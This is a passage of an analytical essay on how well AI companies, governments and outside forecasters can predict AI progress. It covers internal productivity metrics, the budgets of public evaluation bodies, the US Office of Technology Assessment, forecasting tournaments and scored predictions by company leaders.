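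OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could greatly affect the success rate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing this kind of code, agents would succeed on 52 percent of them. If researchers learned to delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the models. Such a shift may explain some of the rise since March. The estimates also depend on software that judges whether an agent succeeded. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

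Staff opinions of the agents are mixed. The median of 101 survey respondents would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. Yet The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that researchers complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce important insights for the pretraining of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A success rate wouldn't show a change like that, from carrying out experiments to suggesting them.

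Anthropic's best-known figure is for how much code its contributors add per day. According to data in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, they added 2.5 times the 2021 to 2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic was doing research eight times as fast. Programming is only part of a researcher's job. In a simple economic model, where programming and everything else matter equally and neither can fully replace the other, research output is

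R = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, R rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. AI models also tend to write longer programs. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers added an estimated 1.8 times as many lines of code when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for that would reduce the increase in code to a factor of about 4.4 and the increase in R to a factor of about 2.1.

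People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code for an extra chart or a small convenience for one experiment. If half of the remaining code had negligible value, R would be only about 1.5. The calculation could also understate R, because it assumes that AI doesn't help with reading, planning or writing up results.

OpenAI's data support some of this caution. The company itself warns that the volume of code is easy to count but hard to interpret. Grendel1209 (2026), an anonymous user of the discussion site LessWrong, points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that in OpenAI's November charts, lines of code per contributor had climbed steeply while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. One possible reason is that experiments also need chips, which faster programming doesn't supply.

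Even a perfect measure of staff productivity would leave room for disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Anthropic estimated that its Mythos model had made employees about four times as productive, but thought that they would have to become roughly forty times as productive to double the pace of AI progress as a whole. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, disputes both estimates in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It doubts the fourfold figure, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work would be enough to double the pace.

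Anthropic has since tried a measure that doesn't depend on lines of code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's research and development work that Claude led, meaning that the model completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. This share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The estimate weights tasks by the time they would take a person, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate for delegated tasks rather than a share of all the work, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company has automated more of its research.

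### What outsiders can work out for themselves

Outsiders have a substitute for some of these sources, though rarely an equally good one.

| What the company has | What outsiders can use instead | How good a substitute it is |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for chips | Investment figures and hardware trends | Good for the total, poor for how a company divides it |
| Private benchmarks | Private tests that independent groups run | Good, but usually only after a model's release |
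| Usage data | Surveys of workers and businesses | Fair, but slower and less detailed |
| Small training runs | Published scaling laws and runs of their own | Good for the general shape, poor for a particular company's next model |
| Unpublished methods | Improvements in released models | Available only in hindsight |
| Models in training | Leaks and company statements | Poor |
| AI's part in research | Company statements | Poor |

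A forecaster outside the companies can therefore do reasonably well on questions where total computing power matters and methods improve steadily. The company information that outsiders can't replace well is mostly about developments that could suddenly speed up or slow down progress: a new method, an unexpectedly strong model, or agents that have begun to do much of the research.

Companies can choose to close part of this gap, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI has argued that companies should be required to track their progress publicly, but until they are, they decide what to publish and when. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company may hesitate to measure or share AI's role in its research because competitors could benefit and regulators might react. They also warn that outside estimates would be "far less reliable" than monitoring by the companies themselves.

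## Why have governments, universities and civil society not built the same ability?

AI companies learned to forecast AI progress because they needed to know whether expensive training runs would pay off. The chips, test runs and staff they paid for to find this out are also what a good forecaster needs. A government or university that wants the same ability has to pay for it separately and justify the cost to voters or donors who may never see a result.

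### The difference in money

The main public and non-profit bodies that study Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have far less to spend than the companies do. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which says the journalist Ed Zitron reported the figure and the Financial Times verified it.

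| Organisation | Funding | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) | Just under two days |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments, raised over six months to August 2026 | A day and a half |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $11 million in fiscal 2026 | Five hours |
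| CAISI, as the White House proposes for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | 14 hours |

The British figure comes from the AI Security Institute's description of itself, METR's from its list of updates, and the American ones from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people just before 2 August, when the office gained the power to demand access to AI models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

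These comparisons exaggerate the problem, because Anthropic spends its computing budget on training models and answering customers' requests, which an outside forecaster doesn't need to do. METR produced the best-known chart of AI progress on a tiny fraction of a developer's budget.

Some forecasting methods are expensive, though. If a frontier model costs $2 billion to train, small test runs at the 1 percent share used in the invented scaling-law example would cost $20 million, nearly twice CAISI's whole budget. People are scarce too. In a statement reproduced in *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom 2026), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build benchmarks fast enough and to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request.

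The United States could afford to spend more on CAISI. The British economy is roughly an eighth the size of the American one, yet Britain's institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House's science director told lawmakers CAISI would benefit from more resources, and that Representative Jay Obernolte thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. The budget request that would raise CAISI's funding to $28 million would also cut NIST's laboratory funding as a whole by about 14 percent.

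### Universities and the people they train

Universities led AI research until fairly recently. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. About 21 percent of new AI PhD graduates in North America went into industry in 2004, and almost 70 percent did in 2020.

According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, companies made 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI identified in 2025, or 91.6 percent. OpenAI alone made 19, and universities made one on their own. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the list represents the work that forecasters of frontier capabilities most want to see from the inside rather than AI research as a whole.

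The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who go to companies has started to fall, from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the story of a "brain drain" from universities. Industry's intake barely changed, from 280 people to 288, while academia's rose from 79 to 145. These figures cover only new graduates whose destination the survey recorded, so they don't show how many established professors left, or whether those who stayed had enough computing power to study frontier models.

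Governments hired nine of the 2024 PhD graduates, about 2 percent, up from 0.7 percent in 2021. Ministries can also hire computer scientists without doctorates or commission work from universities, but nine people a year is very few for two national governments and all their agencies.

Experts also move from AI companies to government and civil society. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR had hired Tom Cunningham, an economist who had been a data scientist at OpenAI.

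Former employees' knowledge of particular models goes out of date quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then a year after somebody leaves a company, its best internal model will have a time horizon about ten times as long as when they left. Their knowledge of how the company tests its models, and of which internal charts its managers trust, should last longer. Governments and non-profits can therefore gain some of the companies' skill by hiring their former staff, but they would have to keep hiring to stay current.

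### How AI research became secret

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in enough detail for anyone to copy. OpenAI used it to build the GPT models and became a competitor to Google, which helps to explain why companies later stopped publishing their central ideas in such detail.

OpenAI gradually shared less about its research. Its founders said in 2015 that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, the company predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months, arguing that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 still gave the model's size and described its training data, although OpenAI sold access to the model rather than releasing it. With GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI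 kept even the size secret. Google also became more restrictive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

Other developers have followed. In 2020, about half of notable models came with openly available training code. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it fully open source for four. However, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which researchers grade developers out of 100, rose from 37 in its first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It has since dropped to 40, according to a summary from Fudan University. The researchers revised their criteria for the latest edition, so part of that drop may be due to stricter criteria.

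Companies say they keep discoveries secret because competitors could copy expensive ones for free, and because criminals or hostile states could use them to build dangerous systems. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that the dangers are real but argues that "Safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could openly look for mistakes. Konwinski is helping to organise an open research commons that would need public and philanthropic money, so the argument is also a case for funding that project.

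Both of the companies' reasons are stronger for methods than for measurements. A training technique would help a competitor immediately, but a chart of how quickly loss has fallen gives away much less if the method behind it stays secret. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently thought so when they published such charts in late 2026. A company could therefore tell forecasters a good deal while keeping most of its secrets. It has little commercial reason to do so, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is withholding something to protect a discovery or just to avoid awkward questions.

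### The office that Congress closed

In 1972 the US Congress set up its own body for anticipating technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Congressional committees requested most of the studies. For each one, the staff brought together a panel of scientists, companies and affected groups, then wrote a report setting out several policies and their likely consequences, leaving the choice to Congress.

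The office published about 750 reports, on subjects as varied as acid rain, lie detectors and missile defence. A 1985 report on information technology research included a case study of artificial intelligence. By the time it closed, the office had about 200 staff and cost roughly $22 million a year. That is more than $45 million in today's money, over four times CAISI's current budget.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and in 1995 they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. Critics also complained that its reports often arrived after the votes they were meant to inform, and that other agencies did similar work. Some Republicans had resented its sceptical studies of Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could reopen the office just by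 funding it.

No single body took over. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, began a small programme of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Members also learn from outsiders. Guests at the first of the Senate's closed forums on AI in 2023 included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, alongside union leaders and researchers.

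Germany offers a partial test of whether the closure mattered. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag opened in 1990 and still exists. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under a contract with parliament, and the parties on the responsible committee normally agree on its topics. This gives each party a reason to keep it, though the American office closed despite having a board drawn from both parties.

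The German office published a study of ChatGPT in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released it. That was fast for a parliamentary report, and it gave German politicians a neutral guide to the technology while others were relying on newspapers. But the study explained a product that millions of people were already using, and the GPT-3 paper had been public for almost three years. The office didn't give Germany early warning, and a similar one probably wouldn't have given the United States much either, unless somebody had told it to look for early signs of new advances.

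Any office that works in the old way would struggle to keep up with AI, because the American studies often took up to two years. If time horizons kept doubling at the recent rate, they would grow about 100-fold during a two-year study. The office could still do valuable work on slower questions, such as how a change in employment would affect pensions, but it would need to publish short updates on model capabilities every few months.

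### Why foresight rarely wins votes

Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years, but a forecasting team that starts work now may take five years to prove its worth. If its warning leads to good preparation, nothing dramatic happens, and voters have no obvious reason to be grateful.

Evidence from natural disasters gives good reason to think that voters don't reward governments for preparing. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results by county with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand, even though each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. It is even harder to win votes by forecasting AI, because most voters have seen a flood but not a disaster caused by AI.

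Politicians also tend to ask for firm evidence before restricting a new technology. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a disaster, but objected to a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" behind it. His request for a forecast was reasonable, but the companies the bill would have regulated held much of the data needed to make one, and several of them opposed the bill.

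The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by experts for some 30 governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them no time to respond. Better forecasting would ease the dilemma, but a government that insists on strong evidence before spending money on AI is unlikely to fund the forecasting.

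Distrust of speculative claims, some of it due to past failed predictions, makes this worse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. An official who remembers such failures has some reason to discount the next prediction, especially when it comes from a company that is raising money. But some politicians go much further. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". A leader who believes that has little reason to want an agency that estimates when such risks might arise.

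Lawmaking is slow even when politicians are interested. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It recommends that governments combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. Scenarios alone can help officials imagine a future, but not judge how soon to prepare for it.

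### Much of the evidence was public

Secrecy and small budgets can't explain why governments missed findings that companies had published for anyone to read for free. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers described scaling laws for language models, some of which held across more than seven orders of magnitude. In May, the GPT-3 paper showed that a much larger model could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples.

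Eleven months later the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The draft regulated AI according to its intended use, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, and contained no rules for general-purpose models like GPT-3. Legislators added those during the negotiations, and the subject became urgent only after ChatGPT was released. The Commission had hundreds of officials and years of advice from an expert group, so it could have assigned someone to read two papers and consider what would happen if the trend continued.

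Some outsiders did try to forecast AI progress. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had not yet joined OpenAI, published a year-by-year sketch of AI up to 2026 that anticipated the rise of chatbots. But people remember this forecast because much of it came true, and forget many others that didn't. An official reading all of them in 2021 would have had trouble telling which would prove accurate.

Many AI researchers had read the papers and were also surprised by what followed. In the large survey of the field, their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2060 in 2022, then fell to 2047 a year later. It would be unfair to blame politicians for missing a conclusion that most of the field hadn't drawn.

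Still, political attention made a large difference. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, and by November the taskforce had become what is now the AI Security Institute. Ministers had decided that the subject mattered, while the companies were no more open than a year earlier and Britain was no richer. The European Parliament likewise asked about the AI Office's technical capacity after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández describes, though the question would have been just as relevant before.

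Political neglect therefore better explains the gap up to about 2022, when the companies still published most of what a forecaster needed. Since GPT-4, secrecy has explained more of it than neglect has. In 2026, even an attentive, well-funded ministry couldn't have seen that pretraining loss was falling faster from February onwards unless a company had shown it the data.

### What more money could change

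More money would help CAISI most. With the $100 million Obernolte suggested, it could employ a team like Britain's, pay for test runs and track progress continuously rather than only when a minister or committee asks. Universities could use public computing power to train small models and study how a model's loss relates to its abilities. Congress could reopen its technology office for less than Anthropic spends on computing in a day.

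More money helps less where hiring rules are the obstacle. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes an office with well over 100 responsibilities that had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds. The Commission generally hires only EU citizens and uses fixed pay scales, and a larger budget doesn't change either rule. The AI Security Institute's founders set it up like a start-up inside government, which may have mattered as much as the £66 million.

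More funding does not give a government the right to see an unreleased model. Britain's institute tests models before release because the companies agree to it, while the EU can now require access. Without either arrangement, a better-funded institute would do better research, but only on the public models available to everyone else. Money also cannot make politicians act on a forecast. Ten-year funding would at least support forecasters past the next election, but a legislature would have to approve it knowing that most of the benefit would come under its successors.

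## Do people inside AI companies forecast better than outsiders?

Anthropic's staff know more than the public about current models, but their predictions for 2030 could still be wrong. A direct test would ask company staff and outsiders to forecast the same events on the same day, and have an independent judge score both groups. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The best substitutes are two large forecasting contests, which didn't report company staff as a separate group, and a few public predictions by company leaders that were specific enough to check.

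### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts in the relevant fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. They include four questions about how well AI would do on particular tests, and both groups thought what actually happened was unlikely:

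| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on Massive Multitask Language Understanding | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
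| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For the superforecasters on the olympiad question it is

(0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

and for the experts it is 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and guessed 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

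The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about these four results, but they were also more optimistic about green technology, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also predicted 60 times as much carbon dioxide removal by machines in 2024 as actually occurred, while superforecasters predicted 32 times as much. The experts' better forecasts on AI may therefore not come from knowing the field from the inside. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI that happened to be correct.

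Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat that rule.

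Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives climatologists and nuclear policy experts as examples of the tournament's experts, who were not a sample of AI company staff. The tournament therefore tested whether knowing a subject helps people forecast it, and provided little evidence on whether seeing unreleased models does.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

In a newer contest focused on AI, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly followers of its newsletter and X account. Epoch AI reviewed the results. About three-quarters of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the public or the experts in most surveys.

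| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
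| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

They predicted benchmarks quite well, apart from Cybench, but were much worse at predicting revenue and public concern. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse from "medium" to "high", which it did.

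Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39 percent of the time if the groups were equally skilled (p = 0.39). Epoch AI didn't compare respondents by employer, so its analysis leaves open whether company staff forecast better or worse than everyone else.

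Some details of the review suggest how much private information would have helped. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2 percent to about 24 percent. OpenAI's staff must have known this before the public did. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards. So forecasts were better once people knew what OpenAI's staff had known a little earlier, though different people answered before and after, and the later group overreacted. The later group may also have started from too high a number, because 24 percent was OpenAI's own measurement and Epoch AI later got at most 18.7 percent for o3.

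Revenue forecasts are weaker evidence of an insider advantage. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, parts of which were months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times. Applying the same growth to the correct starting figure gives about $22 billion, which would have removed roughly 40 percent of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which up-to-date accounts alone wouldn't have corrected.

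Many respondents also wrongly expected developers to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might attract scrutiny. A manager at one of the companies would probably have known better, but from knowing the company's publishing plans rather than from skill at predicting technology.

### A good forecast from public evidence

An outsider made one of the most successful detailed forecasts of AI. In *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a possible history of 2022, then built on it to write one for 2023, and so on up to 2026. Time reports that he joined OpenAI in 2022. According to his own biography, he had previously worked at two non-profits, AI Impacts and then the Center on Long-Term Risk. The center still lists the scenario among its research, so he was probably working there when he published it.

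*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from *What 2026 Looks Like* about the years 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 fully right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another person might have reached somewhat different totals.

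Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he made his predictions by looking at existing technology and asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text could become a chatbot, a chatbot could write notes to itself before answering, and several such models could check one another's work. He anticipated all of these steps. He also anticipated American restrictions on selling chips to China, but put them two years too late. He expected much more AI propaganda than there has been, and too many new chip factories too soon. He thinks he was lucky to get some of the years exactly right.

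Kokotajlo was the most successful outside forecaster of 2021, so comparing him with the average company employee would be unfair. But his record shows that someone without access to internal models could foresee the main direction of AI over several years. He might have found this harder in 2026, now that companies publish less about their methods.

### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. Fore (2025) took him to mean all code produced anywhere, in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*. On that reading, the prediction had clearly proved wrong after six months.

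Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* treats the prediction more charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. Seven months after making it, Amodei told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when the interviewer checked, Amodei said that it was true of many teams and "not uniformly". Redwood Research estimated, based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about half of the code the company added to its shared projects. The share might have been close to 90 percent if it included scripts that people ran once and threw away.

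Redwood Research took Amodei's words to imply about a 65 percent chance that his prediction would come true within six months. It didn't, so that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.42, whereas an outsider who had given it a 20 percent chance would have scored 0.04. The essay predicted it would take 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6.

The later part of the prediction has proved more accurate. In January 2026, about ten months after Amodei spoke, Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote on social media that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). If so, Amodei was too early about the 90 percent but roughly right about the year as a whole, at least for his own company. Cherny didn't explain how the figure was calculated, so it deserves some of the same caution as Amodei's claim.

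There is no sign that the rest of the industry reached that level by March 2026. In February, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 4 percent of the changes saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The total for AI was certainly higher, because programmers also use competing tools and paste in AI-written code under their own names. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* points out that the share across whole industries would be extremely hard to measure.

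Amodei predicted the direction correctly, but his forecast was more accurate for Anthropic than for anyone else, as one would expect if he were generalising from what he saw at work. A legislator planning for the effect on programmers' jobs would have needed a forecast that was accurate for everyone else.

### Forecasts and targets

OpenAI says it met the first part of its best-known prediction on time. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a proper AI researcher by March 2028. He called these goals the core of the company's research programme (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal.

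Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. In October OpenAI's agents finished about 35 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they presumably did worse on tasks of several days. Whether these agents qualify as an intern depends on how much failure a manager would tolerate.

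Even with a perfect definition, OpenAI could influence whether this prediction came true by moving researchers and chips to the project if it fell behind. When a railway company opens a line on the date it announced, passengers learn that its announcements are reliable, not that its managers are good at predicting the future of transport. Altman's announcement was still useful, because anyone who believed it in October 2025 had a better idea of the following year than someone who dismissed it as advertising.

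Questions about a company's own decisions are also a poor test of whether insiders forecast better. OpenAI's staff would have had an advantage on AI Digest's questions about the company's risk ratings, because OpenAI assigns those ratings itself. OpenAI also removed the persuasion category in April 2025, which left one question without an answer. A company has much less control over how quickly its rivals improve or how many people lose their jobs, so forecasts about those are a better test.

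The main dated predictions by company leaders stand as follows in early December 2026:

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed, even at Anthropic, by Redwood Research's estimate |
| AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Roughly met at Anthropic, by Cherny's account; no sign of it elsewhere |
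| Intern-level research assistant at OpenAI | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| Powerful AI systems emerge | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Still open |
| Automated AI researcher at OpenAI | October 2025 | March 2028 | Still open |

### Can people tell how much AI is helping them?

Anthropic's staff find AI more useful than other workers do, and this seems to explain much of their optimism. But METR has found that people can be badly wrong about how useful AI is to them.

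Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The researchers then calculated

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted beforehand that S would be −24 percent, and after finishing they believed it had been −20 percent. It was actually +19 percent. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with AI, and the programmer came away thinking it had taken 80.

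Outside experts made the same mistake. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39 percent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent. The machine-learning group included staff from frontier developers as well as academics, which makes this one of the few scored forecasts known to include insiders. The group had no visible advantage over the economists, but this was only one question, and mixing the staff with academics could have hidden a difference.

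The trial is out of date as a measure of AI tools, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a new one in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI appeared to reduce the time tasks took by 18 percent for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for the new ones (from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). Both ranges include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline to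 take part.

So AI probably did speed up these programmers by early 2026, but nobody knows by how much. METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking about speed and value separately because people also use AI for quick jobs that were hardly worth doing. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

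METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

The survey asked both Anthropic's staff and the public how much time AI saves on suitable tasks. Even employees who answer accurately could overestimate how much AI is accelerating research if they assume it speeds up research as much as it speeds up those tasks. The early trial doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff make this mistake, because it studied different people with much worse tools. METR recommends that AI companies run surveys like its own and ask managers about the value of their teams' work, rather than relying on each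 employee's impression.

### Money, belief and experience

People at AI companies also have a financial reason to expect success. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk. An employee with that much equity might find it hard to conclude that progress is about to stall. Chief executives have a further reason to sound confident, because investors and customers are listening.

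But money can't be the whole explanation. Kokotajlo expected very rapid progress both before he joined and after he left. Companies also have some reason to understate progress, because a frightening forecast may bring regulation. If financial interest were the main cause, people's forecasts should become noticeably more cautious after they sell their shares, but nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

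A related concern is that AI companies attract people who already believe in AI, but this could also give them better forecasters. Kokotajlo told Collier that Shane Legg had one of the best records, and that in the 2000s Legg was already predicting AGI for the late 2020s and then helped to found DeepMind because of it. If people like Legg were right early and went to work on AI as a result, the companies would contain unusually good forecasters whose skill didn't come from private data. They could still be wrong about the 2030s, even if they judged the 2010s well.

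Kokotajlo also thinks that Amodei and some others at OpenAI and Anthropic were too optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive. Amodei rates his own record more favourably. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year is small for someone thinking in decades but large for a government deciding what to do next year, since AI time horizons have recently been growing about tenfold in a year.

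Vague wording makes such records hard to assess. "Plausible" and "may" could mean a 20 percent chance or an 80 percent chance, so Altman and Amodei could have claimed to be right whatever happened. Redwood Research trusts precise statements in Anthropic's technical documents much more than remarks in interviews, because the company has more ways of catching errors in the documents. A chief executive who makes ten clear predictions and gets four wrong is more useful to the public than one who makes none, but Redwood worries that critics could discourage leaders from predicting anything by attacking every wrong prediction.

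### How large is the proven advantage?

The case that insiders forecast better is strongest for their own company's next model. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately from small test runs, and no outsider had the data to do the same. The FrontierMath forecasts suggest that early knowledge of a new model can also help predict a benchmark score a year ahead. Company leaders also know their own plans, and OpenAI carried out the plan it announced.

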